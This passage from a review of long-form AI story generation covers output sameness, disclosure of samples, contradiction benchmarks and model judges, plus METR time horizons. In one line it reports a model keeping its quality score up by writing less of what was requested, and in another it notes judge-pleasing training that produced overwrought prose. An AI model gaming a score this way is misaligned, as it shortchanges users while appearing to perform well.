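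*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) closed this gap by including two human stories for each of 44 Reddit prompts. The two stories for each prompt were 200 to 300 words long and were posted within 15 minutes of each other, so neither writer was likely to have copied the other. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, also wrote two stories per prompt. The basic test was to take one story as a reference and decide which of two others had the more similar narrative. For the largest comparison, with 53,240 such trios, GPT-5 reduced each story to its themes, actions and outcomes, and a program measured how similar these were. On 100 trios that people had also judged, the method's choices matched theirs 82% of the time, while people's choices matched one another's 86% of the time.

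| Reference story | Candidate | How often the candidate was closer than its rival |
|---|---|---|
| By a model | Another story by the same model | Mostly 80–90%, lowest 63% |
| By a model | A human story | 9–17% |
| By a person | Another person's story | 31% |

In the last row, a machine story was usually closer to a given human story than another human story was. Thennal D K and Hatzel suggest that the leading models write something like an average of human stories, which is fairly close to each of them, while the human stories are far apart. A judge who compared one machine story with one human story could find them equally good and miss this pattern.

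The comparison partly favours the humans, because each model wrote both of its stories while two different people wrote the human pair. One person writing twice might also repeat favourite ideas. But this can't explain why stories by different models resembled one another more than they resembled human ones.

The usual ways of making a model's writing more varied did little. The researchers showed each model all the earlier machine stories for a prompt and told it to write something as different as possible, but the results still resembled one another more than they resembled human work. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 cut the similarity among outputs from one version of OLMo, a small open model, from 99% to 77%, but hardly affected versions with further training on preferences or rewards.

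With less guidance, models repeat even names and settings. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four small current models, using only requests such as "Write a story." A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of the stories and a character called Elias in 26.5%, and 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words. Elias was about 900 times as frequent as in contemporary novels. Reading one story would not reveal this repetition, but a reader who drew five at random would have an 83% chance of finding at least two with a lighthouse.

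This may explain some of the disagreement over whether models write creatively. Xu and colleagues point out that a plot can seem original to someone who has read few machine stories and stale to someone who has read many. The best-of-ten calculation assumed independent attempts, so if a model's ten outputs are variations on one story, choosing among them helps less than the formula predicts.

### What to publish with a sample

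Readers can judge a sample much better if its publisher states four things:

| Information | What readers can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| The full prompt | How much of the idea, facts and structure a person supplied |
| The model version and decoding settings | Whether another user could reproduce the result, and whether decoding caused a fault |
| The number of tries, including abandoned prompts | How often the model writes this well or this badly |
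| The selection rule and any edits | Whether the text is typical, the best, the worst or assembled from parts |

The caption to the unicorn story came close to full disclosure in 2019. It gave the human-written opening, the sampling setting, the number of samples and the fact that someone had picked the best, but not how many other openings the researchers had tried. The *Guardian* disclosed its eight drafts and its edits, but only in a note below the article, which ran under the headline "A robot wrote this entire article."

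The simplest selection rule is to fix the prompt in advance and publish the first output. One output can't support a claim about variety under any rule, so the publisher has to release a whole batch from the same prompt. Xu and colleagues found that the size of the batch matters too. They had GPT-4 build a story piece by piece, choosing the most unusual of 100 options at each step. The result seemed as original as a human story when compared with 20 alternative continuations, but it scored 6.4 points lower when compared with 100.

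## How well do current models hold together over 10,000 to 100,000 words?

Excerpts and selected samples leave out most of a long text, so the direct test of global coherence is to have a model write a whole story and then check all of it. Systems built on 2026 models can finish stories of 100,000 words. With the best method tested so far, the rate of reported contradictions stays roughly level between 20,000 and 100,000 words. The stories still contradict themselves, and the counts are rough because careful human reading takes too long at this length and model judges make many mistakes.

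### Outlines and training on long texts

A model that tries to write a long story in one reply often misses the requested length. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* reports that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese model, came within 20% of a 10,000-word target on only 21% of first attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did so on 74%.

One early remedy was to write an outline first. Fan and colleagues had already separated writing the premise from writing the story in 2018. Two later systems, Re3 (2022) and DOC (2023), had a language model expand and revise an outline step by step before it wrote the prose. An outline gives each part of the story a purpose, so the order of events no longer depends on what the model wrote last. But it contains only what was planned in advance. If the model gives a stranger a limp while writing Chapter 3, the limp will not be in the outline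 when the model writes Chapter 9.

Other researchers trained models to write more in a single reply. *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) describes how LongWriter trained models on artificial examples of very long outputs, after which they could produce more than 10,000 words. A successor, LongWriter-Zero, used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, with scores based on length, quality and formatting. The single-reply approach is hard to extend to novels because the whole story has to fit into one reply and good training examples of that length are scarce.

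### Memory that the model updates after each chapter

Writing chapter by chapter removes the limit on length, but the model then needs a record of earlier events. The simplest is a rolling summary, which the model rewrites after each chapter and uses, along with the outline, to write the next one.

Facts can change as the model repeatedly paraphrases them. In one 100,000-word story about a dangerous videotape, a character called Dr Vale says in Chapter 13 that she was born in 1961. By Chapter 36 the summary lists her as "born approximately 1963", and in Chapter 38 her date of birth is 6 February 1963. Her age matters to the plot because the tape harms only people born after 1990, and characters repeat their birth dates to prove who they are. The summary is more than 4,000 words long by then, so it has room for the right year.

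The system in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* uses a structured record instead, which the researchers call the narrative state. It has three parts, shown here with invented entries for the story of Marta:

| Part of the record | How the model updates it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | A new description replaces the old one | *Marta*: widowed, lives alone, believes the back-door key is lost |
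| Past events | New events join the list and stay there | *husband_drowned*: he drowned in the lake in April |
| Open promises | The model adds a promise and deletes it once the story has kept it | *missing_key*: the reader must learn who took the key |

The process runs as follows:

1. The model plans the chapters, from 10 for a 10,000-word story to 40 for a 100,000-word one. The plan then stays the same.
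2. For each chapter, the model receives the user's request, the whole outline and the current record, but none of the earlier prose.
3. It may read up to three earlier chapters and run up to five searches of the text.
4. It writes the chapter. If the length is more than 20% off target, the program rejects the draft.
5. It may correct up to three passages in this chapter or earlier ones, and then it updates the record.

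An update changes only the entries the model specifies, so a birth year in the list of past events cannot change accidentally through rewording. For one story of 110,700 words, the final record held 17 characters, 153 past events and six open promises. The record was about 18,500 words long, a sixth of the story's length.

The record can also preserve a mistake. In a horror story, the bishop who orders an exorcism is called Armitage in the opening chapter and Haldane four chapters later. The model entered "Haldane" in the record, and the later chapters that name the bishop use that name. The process compares a new entry with the earlier text only if the model initiates the check. The model also made few corrections, averaging between 0.1 and 2.3 per story.

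### ConStory-Bench: contradictions in stories of up to 10,000 words

To compare models, Li and colleagues built ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 prompts, each for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. They took the material from existing collections, including the Reddit stories that Fan and colleagues gathered. In 751 prompts, the model gets only a minimal plot idea. In the others, it continues an opening, expands an outline, or fills in the story between a given beginning and end.

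The researchers defined 19 types of error in five groups:

- **Timeline and plot:** conflicting dates or durations, a character in two places at once, effects without causes, abandoned plot threads
- **Characters:** forgotten experiences, knowledge a character could not have, skills that come and go
- **Setting:** broken rules of the story's world, ignored social rules, places that move
- **Facts:** changes in appearance, names or numbers
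- **Style:** unexplained shifts in narrator, tone or manner of writing

A model judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, searches each story for one group of errors at a time. It extracts suspicious passages, compares them in pairs, and quotes both sides of every contradiction it reports, so that a person can check the verdict. Li and colleagues then calculate an error density for each story:

error density = number of errors / (number of words / 10,000)

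Two errors in 8,000 words give a density of 2.5. A model's score is the average over all its stories.

| Writer | Error density | Average words | Errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.113 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.537 | 6,237 | 0.27 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 0.669 | 13,393 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
| DOME | 1.033 | 8,399 | 0.84 |

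(DOME is a system that adds a changing outline and a database of story facts to a language model.)

GPT-5 and GPT-4o both averaged 0.09 errors per story, but GPT-5 wrote seven times as many words. At least 91% of each model's stories had no reported error. GPT-4o never wrote a story longer than 3,000 words, although every prompt asked for at least 8,000, so nobody knows how often it would have contradicted itself at the requested length.

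Density corrects for length but gives no credit for finishing the job. A clean story of 800 words and a clean story of 8,000 words both score zero. Li and colleagues therefore also rank the models on each prompt by

words / (1 + errors)

and average the ranks. GPT-5's average rank was 3.05 and GPT-4o's was 17.59. This score has the opposite weakness, since it rewards length for its own sake. A 9,000-word story with one contradiction scores 4,500 and beats a flawless story of 4,000 words.

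Most of the reported errors involved facts or timelines. Most models also had a higher error density when they invented a story from a minimal idea. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 0.67 on those prompts and 0.39 when it continued an existing opening. This may be because a minimal prompt supplies fewer facts, so the model has to make up more of them and remember them.

The distance between the two halves of a contradiction varied with the type of error. The last column below converts the average distance for a story of 9,000 words:

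| Type of contradiction | Distance as share of story | Distance in words |
|---|---|---|
| Geography | 31.0% | 2,800 |
| Dates and seasons | 29.7% | 2,700 |
| Characters' memories | 25.4% | 2,300 |
| Numbers | 23.8% | 2,100 |
| Names | 23.3% | 2,100 |
| Narrator's point of view | 4.7% | 400 |

On average, only shifts in point of view fell within a single page. In GPT-5's stories, the average distance between conflicting dates was 47.7% of the story's length, or about 4,300 words. This could mean that stronger models make their remaining mistakes over longer distances, but the evidence is weak because GPT-5 had only about 180 reported errors across all 19 types, and its violations of a story world's rules were very close together.

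### How much does the judge miss?

Li and colleagues tested their judge on 200 stories in which a language model had planted 1,000 errors. The judge found 55% of the errors. Two professional web novelists who read the same stories found an average of 13.9% according to the paper's results table, or 17.1% according to its text.

The novelists' result shows that cheap human checking is a poor substitute for the model judge. It does not show that people are bad at finding contradictions. The novelists were paid one dollar per story and finished all 200 in two days. If they worked eight hours a day, they had less than five minutes to read each story, look for 19 types of error, and copy out both passages for each error. A copy editor with a day for each story would probably find many more.

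The judge also reported 72 errors that matched no planted error. Some of these reports may have been correct, because the model that wrote the test stories, a large version of Qwen3, probably made some unplanted mistakes. It averaged 0.27 reported errors per story on the main benchmark.

If the judge also misses 45% of real errors, the densities in the table are well below the true values. The ranking is less affected if the judge misses about the same share of errors for every model, but it may miss a larger share for stronger models if their mistakes are subtler.

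### From 10,000 to 100,000 words

Li and colleagues' method cannot simply be applied to a novel, because a judge leaves out more of the contradictions as the text gets longer. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* describes a trial with whole stories written by an early version of its system:

| Story length | Contradictions reported per story | Per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
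| 20,000 words | 3.7 | 1.78 |
| 50,000 words | 6.8 | 1.32 |
| 100,000 words | 9.3 | 0.91 |

The density halved between the shortest stories and the longest, as if the system had become twice as consistent when it wrote five times as much. But what the judge measures is

reported density = true density × share of errors reported + false alarms per 10,000 words

so the reported density falls whenever the share does, even if the writing stays the same.

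To keep the share steady, the researchers put a marker before roughly the final 10,000 words and had the judge report only contradictions whose later passage came after the marker. If Marta's husband drowns in Chapter 1 of 40, the judge should report a scene in Chapter 39 where he is alive, but not one in Chapter 12.

This works only if the judge can still recall a detail from 90,000 words earlier. The researchers planted 120 contradictions, with up to 101,000 words between the two halves, and the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reported every one. In an earlier trial, a weaker judge's score fell from 93% on the shorter stories to 53% on the longer ones. The planted sentences were easy to spot, so the perfect score rules out simple forgetting but is little evidence that the judge would catch subtle errors. The researchers also planted 24 pairs of sentences that were consistent with each other, and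 the judge wrongly reported six of them as the type of contradiction being tested.

In the main experiment, two models wrote from 100 of the ConStory-Bench prompts, or 50 for the longest stories. Each model used the same outlines with both kinds of memory. The table gives reported contradictions per 10,000 words in the final window:

| Model and memory | 10,000 words | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
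|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rolling summary | 9.2 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, state tracking | 6.4 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, rolling summary | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, state tracking | 6.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.2 |

With rolling summaries, the density of reported contradictions rose with length. With state tracking, it also rose at first, then levelled off and fell. At 100,000 words, state tracking led to 39% fewer reported contradictions than rolling summaries for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 23% fewer for GPT-5.6 Luna. At 10,000 words, it made no reliable difference for GPT-5.6 Luna, presumably because a good summary can still hold nearly everything important in a story that short. Most of the advantage would not have shown up in a test on a single short story.

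More memory did not always reduce contradictions. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote 10,000 words in one reply, the judge reported 9.3 contradictions per 10,000 words, almost the same as with rolling summaries. With DOME, which made about 3,500 calls to the model for each story, the figure was 16.8. The researchers had adapted DOME and tried it on only 20 prompts, so this result may understate what the original can do.

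The structured record explains only part of the gain over summaries, because the system can also read, search and correct earlier chapters. At 20,000 words, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a density of 10.9 with rolling summaries and 8.4 with both the record and access to earlier chapters. The density was 9.4 without the record and 9.8 with the record alone, so the record alone accounts for a bit less than half of the improvement.

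If a whole 100,000-word novel were like its ending, with 7.2 reports per 10,000 words, the judge would report about 70 contradictions. The number of separate mistakes is probably smaller, because the judge filed each planted contradiction under about four types on average and so can count one mistake several times. The figure is also inflated for long stories, because the judge checks for abandoned plot threads across the whole book but divides by the length of the final window. But the judge may also miss many subtle errors. The ending may not be typical either, since a last chapter has more earlier text to contradict than a first chapter does.

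Neither benchmark covers the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which may do better.

### Why the two sets of densities cannot be compared

GPT-5 scored 0.113 on ConStory-Bench, where a higher score means more consistency errors per word. GPT-5.6 Luna, a later OpenAI model, scored 8.0 when it wrote stories of similar length in one reply for prompts from the same benchmark. That is about 70 times the error rate, but OpenAI's models have clearly not become 70 times worse at keeping a story consistent.

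Li and colleagues used o4-mini as the judge, while the later work used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which reports far more errors. The counting rules also differ. According to the later researchers, Li and colleagues' published code counts how many *types* of error a story contains, so five wrong dates count once. Under that rule, GPT-5.6 Luna's figure falls to 5.4, which is still 48 times GPT-5's.

Small changes to the instructions can greatly change how many errors a judge reports. The researchers ran the same judge twice on the same 20 short stories. In one run, the instructions referred to a marker that was missing from the text; in the other, the marker was present. The run with the marker produced nearly three times as many reports, and about the same share were correct. Error density is therefore useful for comparing systems that the same judge scored in the same way, but unlike a word count,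 it depends on the judge and its instructions as well as the story.

### Can anyone judge the quality of a long story?

When a model judge reports a contradiction, it quotes two passages that a person can check. Model judges are much less reliable at deciding which of two stories is better, and a person can't check those verdicts in the same way.

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges with human experts on research reports, scientific surveys, stories and other long texts. Across 32 combinations of model and instructions, the judges agreed with the experts 56% of the time on average, compared with 50% for choosing at random between two texts. The best combination, which included reference material, reached 67%. The average for creative writing was 58%.

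The order of the texts affected some judges' verdicts. When the researchers swapped the order of two pieces of creative writing, GPT-4o-mini contradicted its earlier verdict in 78.7% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 46.0%. Kimi-K2.6 did so in 10.6%, but it agreed with the human preferences 56% of the time. Running a comparison in both orders exposes this bias, but a judge can give consistent verdicts and still prefer different writing from the experts.

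Length was not the main difficulty in judging creative writing. The judges did worse on longer research reports and surveys but not on longer creative pieces. But the creative pieces averaged only about 3,500 tokens, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about novels.

Yang and Jin (2025), in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, did test judges on novels. They collected 600 recently published books, with an average length of 121,000 tokens, and compared models' scores for 150 of them with the average ratings on Goodreads, a website for readers' reviews. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau:

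tau = share of pairs ranked the same way − share ranked the opposite way

A tau of 0 means no agreement, and ignoring ties, a judge ranks (1 + tau) / 2 of all pairs as readers do.

| Judge and method | Tau | Pairs ranked as readers did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole book at once | 0.055 | 53% |
| GPT-4o, from a summary | 0.134 | 57% |
| GPT-4o, chapter by chapter | 0.152 | 58% |
| NovelCritique, from a summary | 0.277 | 64% |

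GPT-4o did worst when it was given the entire book, though the researchers could run that test only on books short enough to fit in its context window. Yang and Jin trained NovelCritique, a much smaller model, on 176,000 reader reviews of other novels. Its lead suggests that judges need to learn what readers like, which is a different skill from processing a long text.

These figures are low partly because the task is hard. All the books had found a publisher, many of their ratings are probably close together, and people mostly rate books they chose to read. A judge that cannot rank published novels might still recognise a very bad one. The general models in the study also date from 2024 or earlier.

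Human evaluation is the usual standard, but papers often report it incompletely. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 research papers from 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate long generated texts. They looked for 20 details that another team would need to interpret or repeat the evaluation, such as the instructions, the pay and how far the raters agreed. Half of the papers gave seven or fewer. Only 9% reported statistical measures such as confidence intervals, and none calculated in advance how many judgments they needed. Mei and colleagues gave credit for any mention of a detail, so their figures make the reporting look more complete than it was. However, a missing detail does not mean that the work was careless, and only 13 of the papers were about story generation.

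The typical paper used three raters and 170 samples. Suppose that a study of this size asks which of two systems wrote the better story, with one independent vote per pair. By the formula used earlier for detection accuracy, the smallest preference it has an 80% chance of detecting is

0.5 + (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5 / √170 = 0.61

Weak human studies would usually fail to detect a real preference of 55% to 45%. They also make it harder to know how good model judges are, because researchers test those judges against human ratings.

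Even a weak human study of novels takes a lot of reading time. At 250 words a minute, a 100,000-word story takes nearly seven hours to read. The researchers used no human readers. Having three people read each memory system's 50 longest stories, for just one of the two models, would have taken about 2,000 hours.

### Consistency and literary merit

Error density favours vague prose over prose full of particulars, because a writer who never mentions a date cannot get one wrong. It can also penalise deliberate effects. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not distinguish a mistake from a surprise ending or from information the author withheld on purpose.

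Good novels also contain contradictions. Arthur Conan Doyle gave Dr Watson a war wound in the shoulder in one Sherlock Holmes novel and in the leg in the next. Neither of the two contradiction studies ran its judge on human fiction, so it is unknown whether a published novelist would get fewer than seven reports per 10,000 words.

Readers care about much besides consistency. Yang and Jin sorted the comments in reviews under eight headings, and coherence is only part of one, plot and structure. Among the headings that describe the book itself, models' scores for plot and characters tracked the overall ratings most closely, ahead of world-building and prose style. This ordering is tentative because it relies on the same model judges that agreed only weakly with readers.

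A high quality score also doesn't always mean few contradictions. In the experiment on stories of up to 100,000 words, a model judge rated writing quality from 1 to 10. GPT-5.6 Luna with state tracking scored between 9.2 and 9.3 at every length, although the same judge reported about seven contradictions per 10,000 words. Either the contradictions did little harm to the stories, or the judge rated quality too leniently to account for them.

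The LongWriter models show that longer stories are not necessarily better. LongWriter-Zero wrote the longest stories of the systems listed above, with an error density slightly below GPT-4o's. But when Rajendhran and colleagues had a model judge compare stories by 14 models and by human authors, LongWriter-Zero ranked last and an earlier LongWriter model second to last. Human authors ranked third, behind GPT-5.4 and almost level with Claude Opus 4.6. Model judges agree poorly with people about creative writing, so the large gap at the bottom of this ranking is more trustworthy than the order at the top.

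They also found that when asked for 8,000 to 12,000 words, most models with downloadable weights got worse, fell short of the requested length, or both. Google's open model Gemma 4 31B kept its quality score up only by writing less and less of what the prompt requested.

Training a model to please a judge can also make its prose overwrought. This happened when Rajendhran and colleagues rewarded models for qualities such as a distinctive voice and emotional richness, and they had to add a penalty for overwrought writing.

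## Does better writing show that a model is more capable in general?

A model that writes better is not always more capable in general, because rewarding a model for its prose can improve the prose without changing its arithmetic. From GPT-2 to GPT-3, writing and most other skills improved together because the newer model had more parameters and more training text. As of 2026, fluent writing is much weaker evidence of general capability, because all the leading models can produce it and developers give them extra training in mathematics and coding that doesn't necessarily change their prose.

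### What a model needs to predict a word

A model that predicts text very well must have picked up some knowledge and some reasoning, because training rewards it for predicting words that grammar alone can't determine. In the text "Marta bought three candles at two euros each and paid with a ten-euro note. The shopkeeper gave her back", grammar is enough to predict an amount of money, but predicting "four" takes something equivalent to arithmetic. Completing "Her cousin was born in Lisbon, the capital of" takes a fact about Portugal. If Ines moved a key from the drawer to the teapot while Marta was out, completing "Marta came home and looked for the key in the" with "drawer" takes some record of what Marta believes.

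Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), though sceptical of this argument, agree in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* that text holds vast amounts of information about the world, and that a model trained only on text could in principle learn much of what people need to use language well. How much it has to learn is less clear, because words like *four* are rare and contribute little to the average loss.

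### Other skills improved along with writing

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on many tasks besides writing news articles. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, GPT-2 had scored 55 on a scale of 0 to 100 that measures overlap with the correct answer. GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples in its input and 85.0 with several. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no examples and 71.2% with several. The second score was a record for systems that answer without looking anything up, even though the other systems had extra training on the task.

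Brown and colleagues also averaged 42 benchmarks for each of their eight model sizes. Scores without examples rose steadily with size, and scores with examples rose faster. Over the same eight models, readers' accuracy at spotting machine-written news fell from 76% to 52%. Someone who ranked the eight by their news articles would therefore have got roughly the right order for the other tasks too. (The researchers warned that their average was not a rigorous benchmark in itself.)

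But these models differed mainly in size, and larger models were generally better at both writing and other tasks. The correlation doesn't show that improving a model's writing improves its other abilities, and it may not hold when something other than size changes. For example, a new decoding rule can make repetitive text readable without adding to the model's knowledge. There were exceptions even within the GPT-3 family. Readers mistook the largest model's articles for human writing about half the time, yet it scored poorly on ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, and on the reading-comprehension tests RACE and QuAC.

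### Form and function

Mahowald and colleagues distinguish two kinds of language ability. *Formal competence* is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as knowing that "are" agrees with "keys" in "The keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet are on the table." *Functional competence* is the ability to use language in the world, which draws on reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of who and what is where, and a sense of what other people think.

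The evidence for this division comes from the human brain, where damage can remove one kind of competence and leave the other. Some people with global aphasia have lost nearly all their language but can still play chess, do arithmetic and work out cause and effect. People with semantic dementia can keep speaking while they lose ordinary knowledge, such as the colour of a pumpkin. Brain scans also show that the areas that respond to sentences do not respond to sums or computer code.

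They therefore warn against two mistakes. The first is to assume that anything good at language must also be good at thought, so that a long, coherent text proves rich knowledge and reasoning. The second is to treat a failure of thought as proof of a poor grasp of language. Marcus and Davis's dining-table test shows why this is a mistake, because GPT-3's plan was absurd but written in good English.

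To show that grammatical form improved first, Mahowald and colleagues compare how different models continued "The meaning of life is". A recurrent network from 2011 wrote about "the tradition of the ancient human reproduction" and became ungrammatical. GPT-2's continuation was grammatical but included "Everything about being with people is tied to those characteristics", which is hard to make sense of. GPT-3 and GPT-4 gave answers a person might have written. One sample per model is weak evidence, and the same researchers warn against relying on single examples, but the broader tests they cite show the same pattern. In those tests, models become strong at grammar at about the scale of GPT-2, and performance then levels off at a high level.

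Models also need little training text to learn grammar. A 2023 competition limited models to 100 million words of training text, less than a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. On a standard test, the best entry chose the grammatical sentence of a pair 86% of the time, compared with 89% for people. If a model trained on so little text can write correct sentences, then writing them is very weak evidence of what else a model can do.

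Long-range coherence is better evidence of general capability than fluent sentences are. In the story of Marta, writing smooth sentences takes formal competence, but staying consistent with her husband's death requires keeping track of events, which Mahowald and colleagues count as functional competence. They note that the brain's language areas do not seem to follow structure above the level of the clause. A model that goes from writing coherent paragraphs to writing coherent chapters has therefore improved at something beyond language in their narrow sense. Coherence is still only one skill among several, so a novel with no contradictions would not show that the model could do algebra.

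None of this proves that a language model separates the two kinds of competence as the brain does. Mahowald and colleagues acknowledge that systems built in different ways can behave alike. The distinction is most useful as a warning about evidence, which requires only that models can be good at one kind of competence and bad at the other.

### Which of their examples later models have overtaken

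The paper's examples of weak function come from GPT-4 and earlier models, and several are out of date:

- **Arithmetic and mathematics.** GPT-4 failed at operations on large numbers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and that it has helped solve long-standing open ones.
- **False beliefs.** Small changes to puzzles like the one about Marta's key pushed earlier models below chance. GPT-6 Astra does much better on such puzzles, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, even when it has to answer without writing out any reasoning.
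- **Keeping track of a story.** Mahowald and colleagues cite a model that wrote, "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." Such slips within two sentences are now rare, but the 2026 systems that write 100,000-word stories still contradict themselves over longer distances.

The overtaken examples don't refute the distinction, because Mahowald and colleagues argued that functional competence would take more than predicting words, and that developers would need further training or added tools. Much of the later progress came that way. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, credits reinforcement learning with driving the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Two models built on the same base could therefore write equally good letters while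 one was far better at proofs.

Lappin supports the distinction in 2026 but adds a complication on the formal side. Several versions of GPT-2 were almost perfect at agreement in "The keys that the man holds are for his car", but fell below chance when researchers inserted "near the cabinet" after "man". A later experimenter gave a different, larger model two solved examples first, and it did at least as well as people. Human participants always get instructions, and the GPT-2 models may have failed partly because they got none. Tests of grammar can therefore mislead in the same way as tests of reasoning.

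### The same gain on three scales

How fast a model seems to improve depends on what the score counts. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if it appears in larger models but not in smaller ones, and so can't be predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these sudden jumps in ability come from the choice of measure.

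Suppose that an answer is 50 tokens long, that a model gets each token right with probability p, and that the tokens are independent. The chance that the whole answer is right is

P(all 50 right) = p⁵⁰

This is the compounding that makes short tests understate progress on long tasks. If p rises from 0.90 to 0.99, three reasonable measures describe the gain very differently:

| Measure | p = 0.90 | p = 0.99 | Change |
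|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens right | 90% | 99% | 1.1 times as many |
| Wrong tokens per answer | 5 | 0.5 | One tenth as many |
| Answers with no mistake | 0.5% | 60.5% | 117 times as many |

Halfway through the improvement, at p = 0.95, only 7.7% of answers are fully correct, so a chart of perfect answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test makes the jump look sharper. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 60% chance of getting none of 100 questions right, which would make it appear to lack the ability completely.

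Addition is the standard example of how the choice of measure can make progress look sudden or gradual. According to Quanta Magazine, Schaeffer and his colleagues replaced all-or-nothing marking with a count of correct digits, and found that scores improved gradually as models got larger. The same choice arises when measuring writing. The share of sentences that read well rises slowly, while the share of novels without a single contradiction could stay at zero for years and then climb quickly.

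Some tasks, however, do require every step to be right. A 50-token password with 49 correct tokens will not work, and a single wrong symbol can stop a program from running. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes this point about general abilities, arguing that people often care about the all-or-nothing result and that researchers may find the smooth measure only in hindsight, once they know which ability has appeared. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Schaeffer and colleagues' claim was about whether the jumps are unpredictable, and that they did not tell anyone to abandon all-or-nothing scores.

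Some jumps remain even with smooth measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two sets of multiple-choice exams at points throughout their training. It tracked accuracy, the probability of the correct answer, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities. A model that gives each of four options 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. All three measures began to improve only after the model's loss had fallen below a certain point. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not others.

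Whether prose should be scored by counting only perfect pages depends on its use. That would be too harsh for a page that is still usable with one clumsy word, but a single missing *not* may make a legal contract unusable.

### METR's time horizon

The organisation METR measures progress by the length of the tasks AI agents can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, so the time horizon is not how long the agent runs.

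METR gives software engineers, machine learning specialists and security experts the same instructions as the agents and times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Each agent then makes about six attempts at every task, a program marks them, and METR fits a curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in minutes, α reflects the agent's ability, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = α / β. For a hypothetical agent with α = 3.5 and β = 0.5, t is 2⁷ = 128 minutes, or about two hours. It would succeed on 74% of half-hour tasks and 27% of tasks that take eight and a half hours.

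| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | About a working week |

The last figure comes from a new set of tasks. METR's older set had too few long tasks, and METR warned that any result above 16 hours was unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. In November 2026 METR published results on longer and more open-ended work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents these results, with a warning in its full title that such abilities are "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that time horizons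 now double about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase per year. By Cotra's account, they doubled a little less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025, which is less than a fourfold increase per year.

In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. A working week is about 40 hours, so the result was near the top of that range.

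### What critics say about the horizon

Equal jumps on METR's time-horizon chart may not be equal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and estimated from the data how a task's difficulty grows with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly grows between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute the exponential trend, but part of the apparent progress just after GPT-4 covered tasks of nearly the same difficulty.

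The human times are also rough. METR had no valid timing for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included this uncertainty in the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single entry in the table above.

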